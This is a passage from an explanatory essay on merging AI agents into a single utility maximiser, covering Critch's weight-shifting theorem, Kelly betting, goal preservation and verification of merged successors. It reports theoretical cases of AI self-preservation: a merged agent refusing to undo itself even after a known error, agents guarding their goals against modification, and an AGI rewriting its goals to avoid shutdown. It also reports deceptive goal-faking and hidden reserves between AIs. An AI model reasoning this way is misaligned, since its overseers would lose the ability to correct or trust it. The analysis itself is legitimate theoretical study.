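where E_A is an expectation calculated with A's probabilities and E_B one calculated with B's.

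To work out what the machine does partway through, Critch imagines a hidden coin that lands on A's side with probability w_A and on B's side with probability w_B. Whichever side it lands on, the world works as that party believes and only that party's utility counts. The average payoff in this imaginary world is the sum above, so a Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for an ordinary agent there. The agent never sees the coin, but each observation is evidence about it. An event that A expected and B did not makes it more likely that the coin landed on A's side.

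This leads to a recursion, a rule that fixes each step in terms of the steps after it. After a series of observations o, the machine takes the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[u_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[u_B | o]

P_A(o) is the probability A originally assigned to those observations, given what the machine had done. E_A[u_A | o] is the utility A would now expect from the action, after updating on the observations and assuming the machine follows the same rule at every later step. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it satisfies this rule for some pair of weights.

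Under the theorem, the machine must judge what is good for each player by that player's own beliefs. It must also shift weight towards whichever player better predicted its observations, in proportion to the probabilities they gave. If the players share beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal and the weights don't change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

A machine built this way would satisfy both agents in Dai's example, who guess different combinations for a safe. It would spend A's dollar on A's combination, which A values at 2.7 given its beliefs, and do the same for B. If A's combination opened the safe, A's weight would grow at least ninefold relative to B's, because A gave that result a probability of 0.9 and B at most 0.1.

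In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights can produce this plan, because a robot with a fixed weight on Alice between 1/3 and 2/3 always halves the cake, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

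If the weights start equal and then shift, a red cake leaves Alice with a weight of 0.9 and Bob with 0.1. Giving the whole cake to Alice then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20. But if half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would halve it whatever its colour, since neither would want to gamble.

The robot cares more about Alice's share when the cake is red. Mongin notes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if the group's utility for an outcome can depend freely on the state of the world in this way. But then nobody can infer a definite set of probabilities from the group's choices. This supports Dai's suspicion that rational AIs might have to merge into an "irrational" one.

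All this applies only to disagreements that survive discussion. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think an even total of white balls unlikely, since the other ball is probably black. If both privately report this, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two. If they told each other, they would both change their minds. Parents in this position should share what they know before they bet on it. Critch suggests that one parent might even concede some weight in exchange for the other's information.

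### Three rainy days

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and each day A gives rain a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. Every rainy day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every dry day divides it by 4. After three rainy days the ratio is 64 to 1, so B's weight has dropped from 1/2 to 1/65.

To see how much B loses from this, suppose that after three days the merged agent divides one unit of a resource, and that each parent's utility is the square root of its share. The shares are then proportional to the squares of the weights.

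| Rainy days | A's weight to B's | B's share | Probability according to A | Probability according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.02% | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 5.9% | 0.384 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 94.1% | 0.096 | 0.384 |
| 0 | 1 to 64 | 99.98% | 0.008 | 0.512 |

B signs because B thinks the first row has less than a 1% chance of happening. By their own beliefs, both parents expect a utility of about 0.91 from this arrangement, compared with 0.71 from an even split. But if the chance of rain is actually 50%, each can expect only about 0.58, and both would have done better with the even split.

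*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for financial markets. If two people disagree about probabilities and each consumes something, an allocation that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs cannot be Pareto optimal under any single true distribution. Blume and colleagues see this as a reason to consider restricting what people can bet on. Two parents could agree to a similar restriction, but each would expect to lose by it.

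### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell implemented the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a paper for the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game where an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of landing the agent on the wrong neighbouring square. Desai and colleagues computed the agent's policy with a standard approximate method, using 331 sample values for the balance between the two principals.

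The agent was first run in a world without slipping, where it set off towards goal 2. Each clean move had a probability of 1 according to Principal 1 and 0.8 according to Principal 2, so eight in a row cut Principal 2's relative weight to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth of its starting value. At frame 9 the agent turned and headed for goal 1. The same policy was then run on slippery ice, where the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

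Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point. From each position, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expectations stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. Desai and colleagues point out that a party in this situation may be tempted to end the cooperation.

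Two runs on a small grid mainly confirm that the program follows the theorem, but they also show that the loss can be sudden. Principal 2's weight shrank a little with every move, yet the agent kept walking towards goal 2 until the balance crossed a threshold.

### Betting influence

Critch describes the machine as settling bets between its owners. The alignment researcher Abram Demski works out the size of these bets in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*. The sizes match the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate.

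One way to follow the rule is to spread all your money over the possible outcomes in proportion to your probabilities. Suppose A and B have $50 each. A bets $40 on rain and $10 on dry weather, and B does the reverse. If it rains, they split the $100 in proportion to their bets on rain, so A gets $80 and B gets $20. After a second rainy day they have about $94 and $6, and after a third the ratio is 64 to 1, which matches the ratio of the weights.

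Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that a market of Kelly bettors always redistributes wealth according to Bayes' rule. The market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and it becomes more accurate as money moves to the better forecasters. In a simulation with 100 bettors whose beliefs never changed, this transfer of money alone made the price closely follow the observed frequency of the event.

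Demski finds it odd that the parents would bet this way. The Kelly criterion makes sense for someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of what they bet, but a parent's utility need not depend on its weight in this way. In the earlier example with iron and zinc, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 gave A the same utility, and crossing either threshold changed it sharply. A selfish bettor would ignore small changes within that range and bet carefully near the thresholds. Demski concludes that the parents are betting for the common good.

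The Kelly bets are only a way of describing what the policy does, and a parent cannot spend its weight as a gambler spends money. B had selfish reasons to accept the whole policy. It thought three rainy days in a row almost impossible, so it was willing to fare badly in that future in return for faring better in the others. The weight B keeps after three rainy days reflects how badly it was willing to fare.

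Gamblers who find the Kelly criterion too risky often stake a fixed fraction of what it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's beliefs part of the way towards the market price. If A and B both staked half the Kelly amount, the first rainy day would leave them with $65 and $35 instead of $80 and $20. Parents could slow the shift in their weights in the same way, but by their own beliefs they would give up part of the gain from merging.

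### What each parent stakes

A parent's future weight under these terms depends on the beliefs it holds on the day it merges. P_A(o) comes from A's original beliefs, which include how A would respond to new evidence but not the corrections A would make on finding a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose B's figure of 0.2 for rain came from an arithmetic error that B would have noticed and corrected the next morning had it stayed independent. The merged agent keeps using 0.2, both to adjust B's weight and to decide what is good for B. B therefore loses three quarters of its relative weight with every rainy day, and the decisions made on its behalf rely on a mistaken forecast.

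Overconfidence is especially harmful because it can reduce a principal's weight to zero, where it stays whatever happens next. A weight of 1/65 can recover, since three dry days would bring A and B back to equality. Principal 1 lost all influence over the agent on the lake because of a single slip. Even small errors add up over time. If it really rains on 80% of days, ten days will typically bring eight rainy ones and two dry ones, for a ratio of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find the same pattern in markets. They show that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run and who is left with nothing.

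Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that such a contract depends on the parties being willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. They leave the case where the parties keep some control over the machine to future work. A losing party that still had its own resources could walk away, or threaten to, and the winner might offer it better terms to stay.

In a complete merger, nobody is left to make that threat. If B's weight is 1/65, the merged agent gives a gain for B 1/64 the weight of an equal gain for A. Returning to an even split of the resource would raise B's utility from 0.02 to 0.71 and lower A's from almost 1 to 0.71. With the weights scaled to 64 for A and 1 for B, the weighted total would fall from 64 to 46, so the merged agent would refuse. More dry weather could restore B's weight, but it would not return anything the merged agent had already spent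 on A's goals.

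## Why the merged agent would refuse to separate

By the third rainy day, the merged agent had little reason to help B, because its weights had shifted to 64 to 1 against B. But a merged agent with nearly even weights would also refuse to undo the merger, even if its parents had agreed about every probability. It would refuse even after learning that they had based their bargain on a false forecast.

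Suppose the merger has fully succeeded. The parents have handed over everything they owned, the merged agent maximises exactly the function they agreed on, and no part of it still works for only one parent. Someone then proposes that it divide its resources and turn back into A and B.

The merged agent judges a proposal to separate as it judges any other, by how the result scores on the merged utility function. The opinions A or B would have had of the proposal matter only if they affect the score.

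The merged agent also doesn't need A and B to get anything done. It has the resources and knowledge of both, so it can bring about whatever they would as separate agents. If a restored A would build a factory, the merged agent can build the same factory. Usually it can do better than the two of them, because it avoids the need for guards, haggling and war. Separating is therefore never better than staying merged, and it is worse whenever it risks conflict or waste.

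And after a complete merger, neither parent remains with the resources or the wish to insist on leaving.

In the framework of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and each branch offers a set of lotteries, one for every strategy the agent could follow from there. An expected-utility maximiser takes the branch whose set contains the best lottery. Staying merged keeps every strategy open, including the one that imitates A and B, so its best lottery is at least as good as any that separation offers. Tarsney adds that such an agent ranks the branches without regard to its own past choices. The merged agent would therefore stay merged even if it had lost every record of the contract, because its decision does not depend on keeping a promise for A and B.

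### A costless correction

In the running example, where each parent's utility is the square root of its share, the Nash bargain gave A 64% of the resource and B 36%, for utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The merged agent scores any outcome as

(4/7) × A's utility + (3/7) × B's utility

so the 64–36 division scores 3.2/7 + 1.8/7 = 5/7, or 0.714.

A year later, the merged agent discovers that the parents had the odds backwards, and that B would have won with probability 5/7. With the right forecast, the Nash bargain would have given 36% to A and 64% to B, the reverse of the original split. Suppose somebody proposes separating the merged agent so that A and B can settle on those terms, and can guarantee that they will do so peacefully.

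| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay merged | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.714 |
| Separate and renegotiate in peace | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.686 |
| Separate and fight, at the original odds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.371 |
| Separate and fight, at the corrected odds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.329 |

The peaceful correction wastes nothing and follows the same rule the parents used. The merged agent still rejects it, because 0.686 is less than 0.714. The agent accepts the new forecast, but the odds of a war mattered only for setting the weights. Now that the weights are fixed, those odds do not affect how it divides the resource.

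Every available division lies on or below the line that touches the frontier at (0.8, 0.6), so no plan can score above 0.714. Separation could match that score only if A and B immediately returned to 64 and 36 with no risk of war. Even a 1% risk of war at the original odds would lower the score to 0.711.

B is still better off merging here, since 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it could have expected from a war at the corrected odds. But if B had been certain to win, war would have been worth 0.7 to it, and it would have done better to fight than to merge. The merged agent would refuse to separate in that case too.

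The merged agent would still respond to evidence about how to serve the two goals, but not to evidence about what the weights should have been. If it learned that some part of the resource was more useful to B than anyone had thought, it would reconsider who should get that part, because a better allocation would raise the score.

### Goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against everything it used to want, so a book-loving agent that foresees this will guard its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a chess robot would resist even a change that made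 it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The parents may have had reason to merge even if agents generally protect their goals. Omohundro's talk describes three exceptions to goal protection. An agent might have a peculiar utility function that refers to itself, or might need the storage space its utility function takes up. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict may gain by visibly changing its goals if this changes how an opponent treats it. The 2013 post applies this idea to war, where a defeated system would rather accept new goals that keep part of its old ones than be destroyed.

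Merging parents are in much the same position. A gives up its old utility function because, by that function, 0.8 is better than 0.5. The merged agent can't make a similar trade by going back, because A changed its goals in return for B doing the same, and there is no longer a separate B to offer anything in return.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a version of Omohundro's claim and show where it fails. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function, so that every outcome gets the maximum score. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

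- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It exploits the bug and stops caring about chess.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but does not foresee that changing itself will change how it acts. It is indifferent to the bug, and might damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and does foresee the effects. It sees that it would win fewer games, and leaves its utility function alone.

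Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent only makes changes to itself that are no worse by its original utility function. A and B therefore need to build a realistic agent. A hedonistic one would abandon the bargain at the first opportunity, though it would have no reason to restore A and B either. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, which is a strong assumption for a real machine.

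Philosophers disagree about how far goal preservation follows from rationality alone. J. Dmitri Gallow considered a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and found only that it is somewhat more likely not to want them changed, which is a weak basis for predicting how an unknown AI would behave. But the parents wrote the merged agent's utility function themselves, so they can calculate how it would respond to a particular proposal.

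Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to pursue it, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the critic thinks she makes her mistake that day, when she still wants a blue wall and chooses something that will prevent it.

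In that discussion, Southan says that the paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals, and that an AI might keep them for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The parents can supply such a reason by building an agent that ranks its options by applying today's merged function to the whole future, including any years in which it might have a different goal. That agent would press Marian's button. If the objection is right, though, the parents cannot assume that every rational successor would press it, so they have to check that theirs would.

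### An agent that guards against its former self

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants only paperclips. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers get nervous and consider turning it off. It thinks of promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear, and that they would probably see this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. This is a good move by its original function, since it would make no paperclips after a shutdown. It later adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three goals equal weight.

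Eventually the AGI becomes powerful enough to do as it likes. Its old goal would now lead it to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a "switch-back mechanism", a program that would restore the old goal once the danger had passed. It does not remember creating one, but its earlier self could have planted false memories, so it devotes considerable computing power to searching for one. It even considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser again, and decides against this only because a switch-back seems too unlikely.

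Miller and colleagues think that many AGIs would take precautions against having their new goals reversed. An agent that changes its goals to win others' trust would serve its old goals even better if it could fool them and change back later. After the change it would not choose to go back, so someone would have to force it to. The expected burden of guarding against this makes changing goals less attractive, though Miller and colleagues do not estimate how large that burden would be.

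A merged agent would have to watch for anything either parent had left behind. It might regard even an ordinary backup of A as a hazard. The backup could do nothing while dormant, but if somebody ran it, the merged agent would face a rival with A's old goal. Erasing the backup would be safest unless it was useful for something else, so there may be less left to restore as time passes.

### A promise and a merger

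The parents could see all this coming and would still want an agent that refuses. To see why, compare a merger with a promise.

Suppose that A and B stay separate and promise to keep the peace and divide the resource 64 to 36. Then A invents a weapon that would guarantee it victory and leave 81% of the resource intact. Keeping the promise is worth √0.64 = 0.8 to A, and breaking it is worth √0.81 = 0.9. A might still keep the promise out of fear of punishment or concern for its reputation, but it now regrets making it. B can foresee this, so B keeps an army, and A keeps one in response.

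If A and B had merged, the merged agent would have no reason to use the same invention. Using it to take everything for A's goal would destroy 19% of the resource and leave nothing for B's goal. The merged agent would then score (4/7) × 0.9 = 0.514, compared with 0.714 if it didn't use the invention.

Miller and colleagues use a simple game to illustrate the weakness of promises. An AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays "Nice", but once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by paying. Alice realises this and plays "Mean", which leaves the AGI worse off than if it could have bound itself to pay. Reputation helps less than it would among humans, because an AGI that cheats Alice could later rewrite its utility function to win back the trust of others, and so has less to lose by cheating.

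Miller and colleagues argue that A has to change its goal, rather than just behave as a merged agent would, because the benefit comes from other agents responding to the change itself. B disarms because it can see that A no longer wants to win. If A kept its old goal and only behaved well, B would not disarm, since it would expect the good behaviour to stop when A's odds improved. This answers the objection that if acting on the new utility function gets better results by the standard of the old one, A should already act that way under the old one.

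A merger that either parent could undo at will would have the same weakness as a promise. If the loser of the coin toss between the paperclip and staple AIs could still pull out, it would, because a 40% chance of winning a war is better than none. The two would then fight the war that the toss was meant to avoid.

With the square-root utilities, reopening the terms would by itself lower each parent's expected utility only slightly. If the odds were equally likely to end up favouring A or B, each would get 0.8 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.7, compared with 0.707 from a permanent even split. The greater loss would come from arming, which each parent would continue in order to improve its terms at the next negotiation. Avoiding that waste was one reason they merged. When the merged agent refuses B a fairer division based on the corrected odds, it does what both parents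 wanted before either knew whom a mistake would favour.

### Distance and copies

A merged agent that spans two galaxies might seem less capable than the original agents were in their own galaxies. Alexander's two AIs come from galaxies about 2.5 million light-years apart, so sending a question and getting an answer would take about five million years, too long for a central mind to manage both galaxies.

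The merged agent would not have to separate to act in distant places, because the parents could use the arrangement that Dai proposed, in which separate machines share one utility function. The part of the agent in Andromeda can then do anything the thumbtack AI could have done there with the same local information. The two parts will sometimes duplicate each other's work or miss a useful exchange, but separate parents at that distance would have the same problems and would also distrust each other.

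Distance causes more trouble if the parents held different beliefs and let their weights shift with the evidence, as in Critch's theorem. Suppose the weights start equal and, as before, A expects rain with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. One part of the agent sees a rainy day and the other a dry one. Until they hear from each other, the first part gives A four times the weight of B, and the second gives B four times the weight of A. When their messages arrive, the observations cancel out and both parts return to equal weights, but by then each has spent millions of years pursuing a different mix of goals.

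A merged agent may also choose to divide itself. Omohundro expects agents to copy themselves, or build proxies that share their goals, and to spread these out so that no single accident destroys them all. Copies of a merged agent all rank outcomes the same way, so none gains by taking resources from another, whereas A and B would each gain by taking the other's share. One copy might make only paperclips and another only thumbtacks, and from outside they could look just like the two original agents. But unlike a restored thumbtack AI, the thumbtack copy would switch to paperclips as soon as this raised the merged score.

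Omohundro adds that each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Even copies might therefore monitor one another to some extent.

### Parents who value their independence

A paperclip AI doesn't care who makes the paperclips, but another AI could have a goal that depends on who is in charge, much as a nation may care a great deal about who governs it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the argument for goal preservation only works if the agent's utility function doesn't itself endorse a change.

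Suppose B gets an extra 0.1 of utility from existing as a separate agent. The merged function includes this preference with B's weight of 3/7, but the merged agent cannot satisfy it without separating. If it divided the resource 64 to 36 and restored A and B, and they lived in peace, the result would score 0.714 + (3/7) × 0.1 = 0.757, so the merged agent would prefer to separate.

But if the restored parents went to war at the original odds, the score would be only 0.414. The merged agent would therefore separate only if it thought peace was more than 87.5% likely. Its parents merged because they could not count on peace, so it might well decide to stay merged.

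A parent would refuse to merge if it valued its independence more than its gain from merging instead of fighting, which is 0.4 for B on these terms. A parent that values its independence less than that might merge because it fears a war, and the merged agent would then look for a safe way to let it go.

### Ties

Separation can at best tie with staying merged, and the argument leaves open what the merged agent would do in a tie. In the earlier example with iron and zinc, a merged agent with a weight of exactly 2/3 on A was indifferent to who got the zinc. Utilities of 100 and 100, 150 and 0, or 120 and 60 all score 100, so it would be indifferent to separating if the parents were sure to reach one of these outcomes peacefully and without losing anything.

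Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. It guarantees that any change such an agent makes to itself is harmless by the agent's own measure, but this does little to protect B, whose utility could fall from 100 to 0 without affecting the merged score. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead assumes that an agent changes itself only for a definite gain, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. Dismantling one agent and building two would presumably take some effort, so the merged agent would usually stay merged. A small payment from outside could be enough to make it separate.

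### Outsiders who treat one agent differently from two

Even the best-designed merged agent cannot control how others respond to it. Alexander expected it to benefit from presenting a united front, but it could sometimes do better as two agents.

Suppose A, B and a third agent, C, must share one unit of the resource, and custom gives each bargainer an equal part. Separately, A and B get a third each. If C treats the merged agent as one bargainer, the merged agent gets only half, less than the two thirds A and B would have had between them. Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga finds that the paradox disappears, at least in one well-known example, when the members of a coalition keep their separate rights to make proposals.

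With half the resource, the merged agent can score at most 0.505. It would do better to turn back into A and B, which would score 0.577 if they took a third each without fighting. It would do better still to send two copies of itself to the negotiations, because two thirds of the resource, divided in the usual proportions, scores 0.583. But this only works if C accepts the copies as two bargainers. If C can inspect their utility functions and insists on two different goals, the merged agent would do best by actually separating.

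Miller and colleagues give much the same conditions for an AGI to change its goals. Other agents' behaviour has to matter to it, and those agents have to be able to at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues expect such observation to be hard to prevent, because an agent's actions reveal what it wants, especially if it operates across light-years. The same conditions made the merger worthwhile. A powerful enough outsider could also threaten to destroy the merged agent unless it separated, and the merged agent might then comply.

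An outsider could also push the merged agent further from one parent's goal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose a war would leave the universe with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while surrender would produce 250 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared utility function, war scores 100 and surrender scores 125, so both AGIs surrender. The former paperclip maximiser agreed to every step, but it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. By its original utility function, it should have fought.

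Miller and colleagues suggest that the thumbtack maximiser's partner should have agreed to the first change only with a permanent rule against any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function. But the thumbtack maximiser might not trust a partner with such a rule, because the partner's new fondness for thumbtacks is less valuable to an ally the more easily a later change could erase it.

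## Whether a merger can be complete enough to bind

The merged agent's refusal to separate depends on A and B having already handed everything they own to an agent with exactly the goal they agreed on. But each would gain by keeping something back, or by secretly building its own goal into the new agent. Each knows this about the other, so they need a way to merge that doesn't rely on trust.

### Building the successor in view of both sides

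Tim Freeman asked how one AI, A, could prove to another, B, what program it runs. He proposed that A and B together watch a new machine being built and see that it runs the program A has announced. A then shuts down and gives the machine all its resources. Dai adapted this into a merger by having B also shut down and hand over its resources, with the machine running a program that both of them chose. Dai named the technology "secure joint construction".

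The transfer is the risky moment. If A transfers its assets first, B could keep its own and attack. The parents could transfer in instalments instead. If each hands over 1% at a time and stops when the other stops, neither can lose much more than 1%. But some assets can't be divided, such as a privilege that depends on a third party.

Dai proposes a remedy that works even for a single transfer. The parents program the successor to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer, and as B would if A fails to transfer. The successor carries out the bargain only if both transfer. In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B, and the Nash bargain is worth 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B.

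| Utilities of A and B | B transfers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| A holds back | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.2 |

Transferring never leaves a parent worse off and sometimes leaves it better off, so A can go first without trusting B. However, a successor that can fight as A would must contain A's war plans, and B has just inspected the successor's program. If B learned A's weaknesses from it, A can no longer count on 0.5 when B holds back.

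Dai conjectured that AIs able to merge in this way could enforce the same agreements as AIs able to read each other's source code. Two LessWrong commenters, Benja and cousin it, worked out what those agreements are for two players. In their model, each player submits a fallback and a joint plan, which may include a shared lottery. If the joint plans match, a machine carries them out. Otherwise, both players use their fallbacks.

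A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. A plan that gives a player less than this will fail, because that player would rather submit a different plan and play safe. Any other plan can hold, because each player can choose a fallback that limits the other to its security level, so neither gains by backing out. If war is the worst that A and B can do to each other, they could enforce any division that gives A between 25% and 96% of the resource. Secure joint construction therefore replaces a court, but the parents still have to bargain over the terms.

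### What an inspection can establish

A LessWrong discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code*, examines the assumption that either side could verify anything. The commenter PaulK suggests that an AI could keep logs that a rival may check at any time against the AI's declared program and visible behaviour. These checks could show that the declared program is running, but could not rule out another program running beside it. To do that, the auditor would need to know the AI's total computing power. If the AI has 100 units and the declared program takes 60, the auditor could demand solutions to puzzles that use up the other 40.

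Another commenter objects that the AI might have found a faster way to do the puzzles, or exploit some quirk of its hardware, and so have spare computing power. PaulK concedes that the scheme would need standardised hardware and suits a lord checking on a vassal better than two equals. The commenter also suspects that nobody can be sure of an AI's motives without simulating it in full, which would take a machine more powerful than the AI. Another participant, Max H, compares the problem to airport security, where the people who design a checkpoint needn't be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as smuggling is hard enough that most travellers leave contraband at home. Max H still regards verification as a hard, unsolved problem.

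Two parent agents can check their successor more easily if they build it as a third agent on neutral ground, where neither controls the site and both can inspect the machine from its first component. But a parent could still secretly build a second successor or only pretend to shut down, so each must also find out what the other has left outside the shared successor.

A small reserve may not matter much. Suppose B leaves behind a hidden machine that controls 4% of the resource and works only for B's goal. The merged agent divides the other 96% in the agreed 64–36 proportions, so B's goal gets nearly 39% of the whole instead of 36%. If the merged agent discovers the reserve, it can reduce its own contribution to B's goal to 32% of the whole, because a 64–36 division of everything still maximises its score. The reserve then gains B nothing unless B can turn it into a weapon.

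### Faked goals

Verifying the successor's program doesn't show that the parents told the truth about what they wanted. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of an agent that demands extra cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie. But if lying gets it enough cake, the agent could rewrite itself to actually get angry without cake, and an inspection would then confirm its claim.

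In the running example, suppose B claims that its utility equals its share, with no diminishing returns. War then appears to be worth 2/7 × 0.49 = 0.14 to B, and the Nash bargain based on this claim gives B about 47% of the resource instead of 36%. That larger share is worth 0.69 under B's original utility function, compared with 0.6 from honest bargaining, so B would gain even if it had to rewrite itself to pass the inspection.

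A can make the same claim about itself. If both do, the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line, and the parents have to draw lots to reach the Nash bargain, with about a 60% chance that A gets everything and a 40% chance that B does. This lottery is worth only about 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B under their original utility functions, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 if both had been honest.

Dai replies that the parents should base the bargain on the goals they really had, which they could reconstruct from records of how each AI was trained. Dai thinks a superintelligence could probably guess another's real utility function quite well. Ngo doubts this, because as AIs get better at detecting deception, their rivals get equally better at deceiving. Another commenter expects AIs to look for ways to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions, and cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example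 of the United States and the Soviet Union, which knowingly left some of each other's spies alone during the Cold War because a spy could report that an apparent attack was a false alarm.

### Agents with no separable utility function

Ngo also objects that joint construction only solves the problem for programs with an explicit utility function. If the parents are neural networks, their goals may be spread across a vast number of numerical settings adjusted in training, in a form that nobody can read.

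Dai answers that the AIs would not have to write their utility functions down. They could isolate the parts of the two networks that score outcomes, and build a successor that optimises a weighted average of the two scores. If some AIs cannot isolate those parts, Dai expects that others can, and would outcompete them because they can merge. Even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. The nearest human equivalent is raising a child, though people hand over their resources as late as they can, whereas these AIs would do it as soon as possible.

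The last reply still allows a merger, but with much less precision. A and B knew their successor's utility function, so they could calculate that it would refuse to separate. Parents who can only say that a successor has "compromise values" would have to judge from its behaviour in tests whether it will keep the bargain.

Engineers already average the weights of neural networks, but this is different from averaging utility functions. These weights are the networks' internal settings, not the numbers that multiply the parents' utility functions. For example, two tiny networks might each score an outcome as paperclips minus waste. In the first, unit 1 counts paperclips, unit 2 counts waste, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. The second has its units in the opposite order, so its output is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two networks always give the same score. But if we average their settings,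 both units measure the same mixture of paperclips and waste, the output multipliers cancel to zero, and the new network scores every outcome 0. Averaging the two scores, as Dai proposes, would have preserved the shared goal exactly.

### Ngo's case for coalitional agency

In 2025, Ngo argued that a group of agents should not aim to become a single maximiser. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get. As with Alexander's paperclips and thumbtacks, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them, unless the weights balance exactly, in which case the merged agent doesn't care who gets it.

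A commenter sees nothing wrong with this. Alice and Bob could build the indifferent agent and let it give all the cake to whichever of them it can supply with fewer resources. If each has an even chance of being that person, then half the time Alice gets a little more than twice what she would have had, so someone whose utility is proportional to cake should accept the deal.

Ngo accepts the arithmetic but thinks the arrangement would fail in practice. Alice and Bob would both have reason to misstate how hard it is to get them cake, and whichever of them learned they would get no cake would want to back out. Outsiders could also exploit the merged agent. Suppose it has $100 to spend, and a cake costs $1 for Bob and $1.01 for Alice, so it buys 100 cakes for Bob. If a friend of Alice's offers to sell the agent cakes for Alice at 99 cents each, it will spend the whole $100 on her instead, at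 a cost to the friend of about $2.

Ngo also objects that the merged agent cannot value anything that neither parent valued. Alice and Bob might want it to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum has no term for that, as the example of Ann and Bob's fruit showed. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky for parents who can't consider every possibility in advance. A merged agent that cared about fairness would partly protect them in cases they had not foreseen.

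Ngo would rather have the parties bargain over a procedure for making decisions. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob picks one. Each gets at least half the cake's value by their own measure, and neither has to trust what the other says they prefer.

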